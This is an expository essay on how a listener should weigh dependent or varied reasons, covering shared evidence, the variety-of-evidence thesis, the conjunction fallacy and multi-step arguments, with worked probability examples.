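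Dietrich and List therefore model guilt or innocence as affecting the evidence, which in turn affects how each juror votes. The jurors are independent only once the evidence is fixed. Each juror has a better than even chance of reaching the verdict that an ideal observer would reach from the same evidence. But even an ideal observer can be wrong, for instance if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime.

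As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. If p₁ is the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and p₀ is the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent, then the likelihood ratio of a unanimous "guilty" vote approaches:

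p₁ / (1 − p₀)

For example, suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, p₁ and p₀ are both 0.9, and each juror has a 0.6 chance of agreeing with the ideal observer. If twelve jurors all vote "guilty", the credence in guilt should be 0.89. If the jurors were instead independent and each right 60 per cent of the time, it should be 0.99. With shared evidence the credence can never pass 0.9, so a court that convicts only above 0.95 could not convict on the vote alone. Dietrich and List point out that even ten million jurors would not be enough in such a case.

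The limit is an average over all the bodies of evidence that would persuade an ideal observer of guilt. Some bodies of evidence are much stronger than others, and someone who examined the evidence might find it overwhelming. But someone who knows only how the jurors voted can't get past that average, however large the jury is. The same is true of a listener who hears that a hundred people condemned the doctor after reading the same newspaper article.

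### Shared evidence, conferring and shared background

People can agree for several reasons besides the truth of what they say. In their 2025 article, Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three forms of dependence, using the example of two doctors who make the same diagnosis:

- **Shared evidence:** both doctors relied on the same test results.
- **Conferring:** one doctor told the other what to expect, or they discussed the case.
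- **Shared background:** both had the same training, so they are liable to make the same mistakes even with separate tests.

It matters which form is present because each calls for a different remedy. Someone who suspects shared evidence should look for a doctor with a new test. Conferring is a reason to collect opinions before the doctors meet, and a shared background is a reason to ask someone who trained elsewhere. (If the listener doesn't know how good the training was, the doctors' agreement also bears on that.)

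A correlation cannot distinguish these forms. If we already knew whether there would be a storm, the reports of the two friends who heard the same weather forecast would have a correlation of about 0.26. With that correlation, the formula for normal signals gives combined odds of 3.3 to 1, very close to the correct 3.25. But as the number of friends grows without limit, the formula's odds approach about 17 to 1, although a single forecast can't justify more than 4 to 1. The formula is therefore a poor guide for large groups that rely on one fallible source.

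Conferring can also give some people's opinions too much weight. In an example from Fernandes, three experts forecast 1, 5 and 3, so the average is 3. Suppose they stand in a line, hear their immediate neighbours' forecasts, and each report the average of the forecasts they know. If the expert who said 5 is in the middle, the reports are 3, 3 and 4, with an average of 3.33. If the expert who said 1 is in the middle, the average is 2.67. The middle expert's forecast enters all three reports, so a decision-maker who doesn't know who talked to whom will give it too much weight. Fernandes shows that this distortion doesn't occur when everyone has the same number of contacts. Among networks with few links, it is greatest when everyone talks to one central person.

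### When dependence makes a report more informative

Dependence between sources can increase what their reports are worth as well as reduce it. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that when one source has seen another's report, their reports can support a conclusion more than independent ones would, provided that the listener has heard only one of them or that the two conflict.

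An earlier paper from the same group, *Integrating dependent evidence* by Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), gives a worked example. A plane has crashed, and sabotage is as likely as not. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, each make a mistake 20 per cent of the time when they work alone. In one version, Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own. This halves her error rate to 10 per cent if Campbell is right, and doubles it to 40 per cent if Campbell is wrong. The credence in sabotage should then be:

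| What the listener has heard | Bailey read Campbell's report | Bailey worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey says sabotage | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bailey says sabotage, Campbell says accident | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both say sabotage | 0.90 | 0.94 |

When the listener has heard only from Bailey, her report deserves more credence if she has read Campbell's, because Campbell is usually right and so usually makes her more accurate. If Bailey reports sabotage after reading Campbell's report that there was none, either Campbell was right and Bailey ignored good advice, which she seldom does, or Campbell was wrong and Bailey resisted being misled. The second is more probable. The familiar discount for a shared source applies only when they agree, since Bailey may simply have followed Campbell.

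The size of this advantage depends heavily on how much reading the report helps or harms Bailey's accuracy. Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 people in the United States to estimate Bailey's error rate, and the median answers were 15 per cent if Campbell was right and 36 per cent if Campbell was wrong. With those figures, the advantage nearly disappears. The credence is 0.81 instead of 0.80 after Bailey's report alone, and 0.52 instead of 0.50 when the experts conflict.

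The participants also said which version gave more support to the sabotage theory. The researchers compared each person's answer with the one implied by that person's own estimates. When the experts agreed, 46 per cent of answers matched. Only 34 per cent matched when Bailey alone had reported, and 36 per cent when the experts disagreed, no better than choosing at random among the three possible answers. Most people seem to follow a rough rule that independent sources are better, even where their own estimates imply otherwise.

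### Reports that come through other people

These calculations all assume that the listener hears directly from the sources. But people learn much of what they know secondhand, and Pilditch and colleagues (2025) argue that current Bayesian methods can't handle this properly.

The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones it directly affects. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the variables that directly affect it. With these tables, a computer can work out how learning the value of one variable should change the probability of another. In the storm example, arrows run from the storm to the forecasts and from the forecasts to Alex and Jessie.

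Now suppose that Alex and Jessie talk to a third friend, Danny, and the listener hears only from him. Pilditch and colleagues give Danny a 70 per cent chance of predicting a storm if both friends do, 50 per cent if one does and 30 per cent if neither does. With these probabilities, Danny's prediction is equally strong evidence of a storm whether or not Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast, even though we might expect a shared forecast to matter.

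They attribute this result to using the same table for Danny in both cases, but it is due to the particular percentages in that table. Each friend who predicts a storm makes Danny 20 percentage points more likely to predict one, so it makes no difference how often the two agree. If Danny instead predicted a storm only when both friends did, his table would still be the same in both cases, but the credence after hearing from him would be 0.82 with separate forecasts and 0.76 with a shared one. A Bayesian network can therefore account for dependence among people the listener never meets, as long as somebody knows how the go-between behaves.

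This correction doesn't affect their more general argument. Danny's table describes what he does, not what he ought to do. If he should trust his friends less because they heard the same forecast, someone has to work out how much less before putting that discount into the table. The network can't supply the discount, because the network represents an outside observer's beliefs, and Danny would have to be both an observer and one of the things observed.

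Accounting for shared sources is also difficult in practice, because people rarely know who has talked to whom in a large network. Conversations go in both directions, but standard Bayesian networks don't allow loops, and exact calculations quickly become unmanageable as a network grows. Researchers who simulate social networks therefore usually have each simulated person treat their contacts as independent. As a result, they count the same evidence more than once and end up with more extreme beliefs than it warrants.

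### Overlap between premises in student essays

Reasons in ordinary arguments also overlap. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) measured this in 402 persuasive essays by students, in which annotators had marked the claims and the premises supporting them. The researchers used a language model, which assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), to calculate how much more predictable a claim's wording became when its premises came before it. They expressed this gain in bits per token.

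| Premises for the claim | Number of claims | Information per premise | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 307 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 159 | 0.48 | 1.92 |

Claims with four premises had only about a third more total information than those with two. Two premises for the claim that dancing is important in every culture overlapped almost completely: that dancing shows a culture's civilization, and that people dance to entertain themselves. Other pairs gave more information together than separately, such as two premises for the importance of keeping up a high pace, one about the chance of success and the other about laziness. This extra information from combining premises outweighed the overlap in 32 per cent of the arguments with two premises and 24 per cent of those with four.

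Goodall and colleagues found the same pattern with three language models. However, they measured how well premises predict the words of a claim, not how strongly the premises support its truth. A premise can make a claim easy to predict just by mentioning the same topic, and a false claim may be as predictable as a true one. The researchers also compared different claims, rather than adding premises to the same claim one at a time. The results are good evidence that students' premises tend to overlap, but we can't use the results to set the value of ρ in the formula.

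### Whether people allow for dependence

People might double-count dependent reports because they don't notice the dependence, or because they notice it and don't adjust. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case, each with a 10 per cent starting probability that the patient had a tumour or that the suspect was guilty. In each case, a novice investigator who was wrong one time in five and a senior investigator who was wrong one time in twenty both reported that this was so. In one case, the second investigator had read the first one's report.

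The participants noticed the difference. On average, they rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 out of 100 when the investigator had read the first report and 11 when the investigator had not. But their final estimates of the probability that the patient was ill or the suspect guilty hardly differed, at 84 and 87 per cent.

If the reports are independent, the correct figure is 89 per cent. If the second investigator merely copied the first, it is 68 per cent when the senior reported first and 31 per cent when the novice did. If one investigator had read the other's report, the correct figure depends on how much that report influenced the second, which the story didn't specify. People who perceived more dependence did move less after the second report, but the correlation was weak, about −0.2. Strittmatter and colleagues also asked for the estimates needed to calculate what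 each person should have concluded, and these estimates didn't differ between the two conditions either. The study therefore shows that most people failed to act on a dependence they had noticed, but it doesn't show how large their error was.

*Shared Evidence* by Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2019) found a similar result when 196 people were asked to diagnose a disease from laboratory technicians' reports. For some participants, the first two technicians had examined the same cell sample, and for others they had examined different ones. This made no detectable difference to people's estimates. It should have made a small one, because the correct credence after two positive reports was 0.89 with separate samples and 0.85 with a shared one. Ignoring the shared sample would cause only a small error with two reports, but a large one with twenty.

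*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) describes a later experiment with 465 people that combined all three forms of dependence in a story about a warehouse fire. Most participants preferred to hear from an investigator who had not seen the earlier report, but they didn't give that investigator's report more weight. The design may be partly responsible, because everyone read both investigators' reports and had to imagine having seen only one.

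Some people avoid this mistake. *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (Xie and Hayes, 2022) reports three experiments in which people generally ignored whether informants had heard each other's testimony, but a minority who considered independent evidence more valuable gave it more weight. Strittmatter and colleagues describe the earlier research as mixed. In studies of an "illusion of consensus" by Yousif and colleagues, people trusted agreement among dependent sources about as much as agreement among independent ones, but in other studies people valued independent opinions more.

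Speakers can make the mistake less likely by including details that identify their source. In an example from the 2025 article by Pilditch and colleagues, a listener who hears from several neighbours that someone saw a bear may think there were several sightings. If each neighbour says that John saw it on Tuesday at 10 p.m., the listener can tell that there was only one.

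## Different kinds of reason or more of the same kind

In the storm example, a friend who had heard a separate forecast added more than one who had heard the same forecast as Alex. More generally, philosophers of science hold that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than uniform evidence does. They call this the variety-of-evidence thesis.

"Other things being equal" means that each piece of evidence would have the same force on its own. Without this condition the thesis is false, since two strong reasons of one kind can outweigh two weak reasons of different kinds. The thesis has exceptions even with the condition, and these affect whether a speaker who has given one reason should look for another of the same kind or one of a different kind.

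### A source that may be guessing

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) presents a model in which uniform evidence sometimes supports a hypothesis more strongly than varied evidence does. The model is easiest to follow through an example, such as a patient who may have an infection.

The hypothesis is that the patient is infected, and the listener starts with a credence of 0.5. Nobody can observe the infection directly, so a laboratory looks for a "test consequence", something more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the test consequence is a blood marker that 90 per cent of infected people have, but only 10 per cent of uninfected people.

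The listener has a credence of 0.2 that the laboratory is reliable. A reliable laboratory is always right about the marker, while an unreliable one ignores the sample and calls one in five positive at random.

If the marker is present, a reliable laboratory will find it and an unreliable one may report it by guessing, so the probability of a positive report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36. If the marker is absent, only a guess can produce a positive report, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. One positive report raises the credence that the patient is infected from 0.5 to 0.65.

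The patient's doctor can now send a second sample to the same laboratory or to another whose reliability is equally doubtful. Either way, the laboratory looks for the same marker and reports that it is present. In the table, r is the probability that a laboratory is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable one calls a sample positive.

| | Same laboratory twice | Two laboratories |
|---|---|---|
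| Probability of two positives if the marker is present | r + (1 − r)a² = 0.232 | [r + (1 − r)a]² = 0.130 |
| Probability of two positives if it is absent | (1 − r)a² = 0.032 | [(1 − r)a]² = 0.026 |
| Likelihood ratio for the marker | 7.25 | 5.06 |
| Credence that the marker is present | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Credence that the patient is infected | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Two reports from one doubtful laboratory therefore support the hypothesis slightly more than two reports from separate laboratories.

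### Why agreement within one source can count for more

Before any results arrive, two laboratories look safer than one, because the probability that at least one of them is reliable is 0.36, compared with 0.2 for a single laboratory. But a laboratory that guesses will call two samples positive only 4 per cent of the time, so a single laboratory that reports two positives is probably not guessing. The credence that it is reliable rises from 0.2 to 0.38 after the first positive report and to 0.76 after the second.

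With two laboratories, each has produced only one positive report, which could easily be luck, so the probability that at least one is reliable rises only to 0.67. A reliable laboratory finds the marker only if it is present, so the listener should be more confident that the marker is present, and therefore that there is an infection, when both reports come from the same laboratory.

The chance that the single laboratory is unreliable is therefore 0.24, but the chance that both separate laboratories are unreliable is 0.33. Landes and Osimani (2020) discuss a similar reversal for biased agents, where the chance that a single agent is biased is not always higher than the chance that every member of an independent group is biased.

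Bovens and Hartmann prove that one source beats two whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than one half. Two laboratories are therefore always better if each has at least an even chance of being reliable. They are also better if an unreliable laboratory calls at least half of its samples positive, because agreement between one laboratory's results is then weak evidence that it isn't guessing.

Earlier Bayesians explained the value of variety by arguing that after one positive test we expect the same test to come out positive again, so repeating it teaches us less. Bovens and Hartmann agree that the repetition is more predictable. After one positive report, the probability of a second is 0.51 from the same laboratory and 0.30 from a new one. But the earlier argument assumes that the evidence is certain if the hypothesis is true. When the hypothesis only makes the evidence more probable, the listener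 has to compare how probable the second report is with and without an infection. Given the first report, the second is stronger evidence of infection if it comes from the same laboratory (a likelihood ratio of 2.16) than if it comes from a new one (1.75).

### Sources that are biased instead of random

The result depends on the assumption that an unreliable source makes a new guess each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that scientists rarely worry about sources of this kind. If a researcher calculates a correlation twice with the same software and data, the two answers will agree even if the data are misleading.

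Claveau's other example is OPERA, an experiment that in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. If the team had repeated the measurement with the same equipment and obtained the same result, other physicists would probably not have been convinced, because they suspected a hidden fault that would have affected both measurements in the same way. The official explanation was indeed a defect in the detector.

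Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source always gives the same answer. In the laboratory example, there is a 0.16 chance that the laboratory calls every sample positive and a 0.64 chance that it calls every sample negative. The first positive report rules out a laboratory that always reports negative. After that, a repeat from the same laboratory is certain to be positive, whether the laboratory is reliable or biased, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the credence stays at 0.65. Positive reports from two separate laboratories still raise it to 0.77. In this model, two fully independent sources always support the hypothesis more than one source used twice.

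It is worth questioning a witness again if he is making up answers to unexpected questions, because he may well contradict himself. But if he has rehearsed a false story, he will repeat it, and only someone else can expose him.

### Testing one consequence or two

Evidence can also vary in what it is about. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* combines Claveau's biased sources with the test consequences of the original model, to compare two reports about the same consequence with two reports about different consequences.

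They find that separate sources still always beat a shared source, but that testing a second consequence can be worse than testing the first one again. In one of their examples, the consequence is rare but telling. Applied to the infection, it would be a marker that a third of infected people have, but only 1 per cent of others. The listener trusts the laboratory fairly well, with a credence of 0.75 that it is reliable, and a third of unreliable laboratories call everything positive. One positive report raises the credence in the infection from 0.5 to 0.79. Their formulas give these credences after a second:

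| | Same laboratory | Two laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Same marker again | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| A different marker, equally rare | 0.67 | 0.93 |

When the same laboratory reports a second rare marker, credence in the hypothesis falls, even though the report favours it. An infected patient has only about one chance in nine of having both markers, so a report of both raises the probability that the laboratory calls every sample positive from 0.39 to 0.67. Bovens and Hartmann had found that a second positive report can also lower credence when unreliable sources guess.

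With two laboratories, confirming the same marker helps slightly more than finding another, because this marker is almost conclusive once the listener is sure that it is present. But in this example, changing the laboratory matters far more than changing the marker.

Retesting the same consequence can win only if uninfected people lack the marker more often than infected people have it. In a review of medical screening tests that Claveau and Grenier cite, tests that met this condition outnumbered the opposite kind. In their model, retesting won in 28 per cent of the space of possible values with one source and in 18 per cent with two. Nobody knows how often each combination of values occurs in practice, so these percentages don't measure the real chances of failure. Changing both the source and the consequence always beat changing neither.

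### Degrees of independence

Most pairs of sources are partly independent. ICARUS, another experiment that measured the speed of neutrinos, had its own detector but used the same beam as OPERA.

Claveau measured independence on a scale from 0, where both reports share every possible fault, to 1, where they share none. More independence sometimes meant less confirmation, although full independence always gave more confirmation than none. This happened only if the listener thought each source at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable, so Claveau suggested that the result might just be a warning against very weak sources. Claveau and Grenier then found that if the reports concern different consequences, more independence can reduce confirmation however reliable the sources are.

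Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, shows that Claveau's scale is faulty because it can produce negative probabilities. If r is the probability that each source is reliable and d is the degree of independence, the scale sets the probability that both sources are reliable at r to the power of 1 + d. It treats the other ways in which the sources can match similarly, and derives the remaining probabilities from these. Suppose each source has a 2.5 per cent chance of being reliable, 90 per cent of unreliable sources are always positive, and d is 0.2. The probability that the first source is reliable and the second always positive is then about −0.0003.

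Landes proposes a simpler scale, on which a degree of 0.3 means a 0.3 chance that the sources are fully independent and a 0.7 chance that they are fully dependent. Intermediate degrees then never create new failures. This is unsurprising, because a mixture of two cases always gives a credence between the credences for each case.

Some of Claveau's counterexamples also survive the criticism because they involve no negative probabilities. In one that Landes plots, each source has a 5 per cent chance of being reliable, and 80 per cent of unreliable sources are always positive. Two positive reports raise the credence from 0.5 to 0.516 if the sources are fully dependent, 0.514 if their independence is 0.1, and 0.532 if they are fully independent. Slight independence therefore gives a lower credence than none, but the difference is far too small to affect anyone's decision.

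The faulty scale also undermines Claveau and Grenier's results for intermediate degrees, but not their comparisons between the extremes, including the rare markers. They conclude that variety is a good rule of thumb with exceptions. *Variety of Evidence* (Landes 2018) instead defines variety using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and also finds that the thesis holds in many models but not all.

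### Sources that are neither perfect nor worthless

In all the calculations so far, a reliable source never makes a mistake and an unreliable one provides no information. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, change both assumptions. They object that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long run of consistent results from one instrument never seems too good to be true. In their own model, reliable sources make occasional errors. Biased sources, such as drug trials funded by the manufacturer, give positive results too often but are still somewhat more likely to do so when the hypothesis is true.

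Agreement within one source now lowers trust in that source, because two positive results make it more likely that the source is biased. Two positive results from one source can support the hypothesis more than one from each of two sources only if a biased source's positive result has a higher likelihood ratio than a reliable source's.

Suppose an unbiased trial gives a positive result for 80 per cent of effective drugs and 5 per cent of ineffective ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. A biased trial gives a positive result for every effective drug and 30 per cent of ineffective ones, a ratio of 3.3. Suppose also that a research group has an even chance of being biased, and that the drug has a 0.1 chance of being effective. Two positive trials from one group raise the drug's chance of being effective to 0.66, while two from separate groups raise it to 0.75.

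One group does better only if biased trials pass fewer than 6.25 per cent of ineffective drugs. (*Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, by Osimani and Landes, puts the threshold at 21 per cent, but it uses rates of 95 and 20 per cent in place of 80 and 5.) At 5.5 per cent, one group does better, but the credence is about 0.97 either way. So with these error rates, the thesis fails only when the bias is too slight to matter.

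### Three bad outcomes, or an outcome, a promise and a right

Suppose one speaker argues that the doctor was wrong to withhold the terminal diagnosis and gives three reasons, all about consequences. The patient lost the chance to put her affairs in order, she went through a painful treatment for nothing, and her children never said goodbye. A second speaker gives only the first reason, then adds that the doctor had promised to tell the patient her results and that patients have a right to know what is wrong with them.

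The line of thought behind each reason corresponds to the laboratory. The three bad outcomes count against the doctor only if withholding a diagnosis is wrong partly because of its consequences, so a listener who doubts this should doubt all three reasons together. Hearing about more bad outcomes does not remove that doubt. The case is therefore closer to Claveau's biased laboratory than to one that guesses.

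Suppose the listener gives each line of thought a credence of 0.7 of being sound and considers the lines independent. Each reason has a likelihood ratio of 3 if its line of thought is sound and 1 if not, and the listener starts at 0.5:

| Number of reasons | All from consequences | Each from a different line of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The first speaker could keep listing bad outcomes without raising the credence above 0.85, because there would still be a 0.3 chance that outcomes are irrelevant. The second speaker has no such limit as long as there are new lines of thought to offer.

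Reasons with different labels are not always independent, though. If the patient had later told the doctor that she would rather not know, both the promise and the right would lose much of their force. A speaker who wants variety should look for reasons that no single discovery would undermine all at once.

Variety also makes a case less convincing when the other lines of thought are weaker. A listener might be 95 per cent confident that consequences matter here, but only 30 per cent confident that promises do and 30 per cent that rights do. The three bad outcomes would bring this listener's credence in the conclusion to 0.94, and the mixed set only to 0.82. A speaker addressing a convinced utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences alone, should keep talking about consequences.

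Consistency within one line of thought supports an argument most when the listener distrusts that line of thought and it could easily have proved inconsistent. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.2 in the moral principle that the speaker uses against the doctor. The listener tests the principle on three other cases where they are already sure of the right verdict. A sound principle would give the right verdict in all three, while an unsound one would have an even chance of doing so in each. If the principle passes all three, the listener's credence in it should rise to 0.67, which also strengthens the argument against the doctor. But this increase is justified only if the speaker didn't choose the cases. If anyone could find three cases where an unsound principle gives the right verdict, success in those cases is no reason to trust the principle.

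Claveau and Grenier's rare markers also have a counterpart in arguments. Suppose the patient's brother says that the doctor laughed about her illness, and then that the doctor forged her signature on a consent form. Either act would be damning, but few doctors do such things, even among those who treat their patients badly. The listener may reasonably believe less of the story after the second accusation than after the first. A nurse who also heard the doctor laugh would help the brother's case more than a third accusation from him.

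## Added detail and longer chains of reasoning

Her brother made his story harder to believe by accusing the doctor of forgery as well as laughing at the patient's illness. Ordinary details also make a story less likely to be entirely true, because each added claim could be false.

### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule of probability theory says that two claims are never more probable together than either is alone:

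P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) ≤ P(A)

Two claims, A and B, cannot be more probable together than A is alone. This holds whether or not the claims are independent, because every case in which both are true is also a case in which A is true.

Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.8 that the patient asked to know the truth. If she did, there is a 0.7 chance that she asked on the evening before the scan, and if she asked then, there is a 0.5 chance that her sister was in the room. The probability that she asked that evening is therefore 0.56, and the probability that she asked that evening with her sister in the room is 0.28. The listener's credence that she asked at all can stay at 0.8. Adding a detail lowers the probability of the whole story unless the listener is already certain of that detail, given the rest of the story.

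### Detail that makes a claim seem likelier

People often judge a claim to be more probable when it has more detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she was deeply concerned about discrimination. The students chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most of them, 85 per cent, chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy.

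The error was hard to remove. When the researchers asked another group which statement they would bet on, 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent rated her as more probable. Doctors made a similar mistake when asked about a woman with a blood clot in her lung. They tended to rank partial paralysis together with shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis alone. Over five such problems, an average of 91 per cent of the doctors' rankings broke the rule.

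Tversky and Kahneman also tested the effect of adding a detail that explains an event, as speakers often do in arguments. They told students about a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank four possible findings by likelihood. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23 per cent ranked this above his being a drug addict. For another group, the researchers added a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. In that group, 50 per cent ranked the killing above drug addiction, even though the added motive ruled out killings for revenge or in self-defence.

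In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference, mostly professional analysts, to estimate the probabilities of events in the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 per cent to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group gave 0.47 per cent to a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. At least one of these averages must be wrong, but the experiment can't show which. Perhaps the first group hadn't thought of an invasion and gave too low a figure. Hearing a scenario can reasonably raise someone's credence in an outcome by making them aware of a way it could happen, but they must then consider the outcome at least as probable as the scenario.

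### Why people make the mistake

Critics have suggested that participants misunderstood the questions. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she isn't a feminist. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of the research, describes experiments that also offered "a bank teller and not a feminist" as an option to prevent this reading. In other experiments, researchers used bets to clarify the word "probable", or checked how participants understood "and". The error became less common but remained widespread, so misunderstanding seems to explain only part of it.

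Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a statement fits the description of Linda, and feminism improves the fit. The review proposes, more precisely, that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. Tentori and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a character called O., who has a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the statement they thought most probable: O. is an expert mountaineer, is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Owning an umbrella is more probable than giving music lessons, but a violin degree supports only the music lessons. Of those who wrongly chose a statement with an added detail, 83 per cent chose the music lessons.

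These people seem to confuse how strong an argument is with how much credence its conclusion should have. The violin degree is strong evidence that O. gives music lessons, but O. is still unlikely to be an expert mountaineer who gives them.

Thinking about numbers of people reduces these errors. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65 per cent of students estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 25 per cent when students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11 per cent when they also estimated how many were over 55. A listener can test a detailed story in the same way, by imagining 100 similar cases and estimating in how many each further detail would be true.

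*Burdensome Details*, an online essay, recommends questioning every detail separately. In its main example, a futurist claims that universes replicate through black holes because advanced civilizations manufacture them. Evidence that universes replicate would support only the first part of this claim. Likewise, proof that a patient asked for the truth does not establish that her doctor ignored her out of cowardice.

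Detail can be useful even though it makes a claim less probable. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation may be more valuable than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. So a speaker may have good reason to be specific, as long as the listener doesn't mistake a more informative claim for a more probable one.

### Multiplying along a chain

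Arguments with several steps face the same problem. Suppose a listener accepts that the patient told a nurse she wanted to hear any diagnosis in full. A speaker argues from this that the doctor acted wrongly, in five steps:

1. The nurse passed on the request.
2. The doctor understood it.
3. The patient hadn't changed her mind when the results arrived.
4. The doctor had an opportunity to tell her.
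5. There was no strong reason to override her wishes.

Suppose each step has a probability of 0.9 if all the earlier ones are true. The probability that the whole chain holds is then:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Suppose an argument depends on five independent steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being true. Every step looks safe, but there is a 0.41 chance that at least one is false. With ten such steps, the probability that they all hold would be 0.35.

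The argument carries this risk whether or not the speaker spells out the steps. Someone who just says "She asked, so the doctor should have told her" relies on the same five assumptions. The longer version may lower a listener's credence by drawing attention to those assumptions, but then the listener was too confident before. It would be a mistake to prefer the short version because it seems to have fewer weak points.

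### When a step fails but the conclusion is true

The figure of 0.59 is the probability that every step holds, which is not the same as the credence that the doctor acted wrongly. If the nurse forgot to pass on the request, the doctor may still have been wrong not to ask the patient what she wanted to know. The listener has to include such cases:

P(C) = P(C|all steps hold) × P(all steps hold) + P(C|some step fails) × P(some step fails)

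Suppose the probability that the doctor acted wrongly is 1 if all five steps hold and 0.3 if any of them fails. The credence that the doctor acted wrongly should then be 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.71.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga used a chain of this kind to criticize historical arguments for Christian doctrine. He listed six claims, beginning with the existence of God and ending with a church that God preserves from error. He gave each a probability of around 0.8 or 0.9, given the earlier ones, and the product was 0.35. In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, Richard Swinburne replies that this is the probability of all the claims together, and that the doctrine could be true even if some of them are false. Plantinga had acknowledged this by calling the product a minimum. But some of the claims, such as the resurrection of Jesus, are part of the doctrine,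 so it can't be true without them.

Swinburne also notes that a long chain can be strong if its steps fit together well. Suppose someone draws 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and finds that they are all red. A probability of 0.9 that the whole batch is red seems reasonable. We could treat this as a chain of ten predictions, one for each remaining widget, each with a probability of about 0.99 if the earlier ones are correct. A listener therefore can't judge how weak an argument is from the number of steps alone.

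An even longer chain appears in William Roche's review of *Fading Foundations* (2017), a book by Atkinson and Peijnenburg. Each claim has a probability of 0.99 if the one before it is true and 0.04 if it is false. If each claim affects later ones only through the next in line, the results are:

| Number of claims | Credence in the first claim | Probability that all are true | Credence in the last claim |
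|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The last of 100 claims is quite probable even though the whole chain is unlikely to hold. However, an argument from the first claim gives almost no support to the last. Learning that the first claim is true instead of false raises the credence in the last by 0.90 in the chain of three, but by only 0.006 in the chain of 100.

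### Dividing a claim into too many steps

Multiplying probabilities along a chain can also make a conclusion seem too improbable. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each, which implied at most about a 2 per cent chance overall. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online article, reports that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages would have implied at most 25 per cent.

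A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances of passing the last two should be higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), likewise says we must estimate the probability for each stage assuming that the candidate passed all the earlier ones. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so they can make almost anything seem unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

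Yudkowsky advises against using this method at all. That is too strict, since multiplying gives the right answer if the probabilities are right. But it is a good idea to estimate the conclusion's probability directly as well. If the two estimates are far apart, the listener should look for steps whose probabilities are too low, or for other ways the conclusion could be true.

### A likely detail can increase trust

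The conjunction rule applies to claims judged on the same evidence. If a speaker adds evidence along with a claim, the longer story can deserve more credence than the shorter one did before. Swinburne defends his historical argument on the grounds that he introduces new evidence as he goes. For example, a listener might start with a credence of 0.6 that the patient asked for the truth. After seeing her written request, the listener might have a credence of 0.95 that she asked in writing. The credence that she asked must then also be at least 0.95.

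In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the extra evidence can be the speaker's own report of a detail. As with the laboratories, a reliable speaker reports exactly what is true and an unreliable one reports at random.

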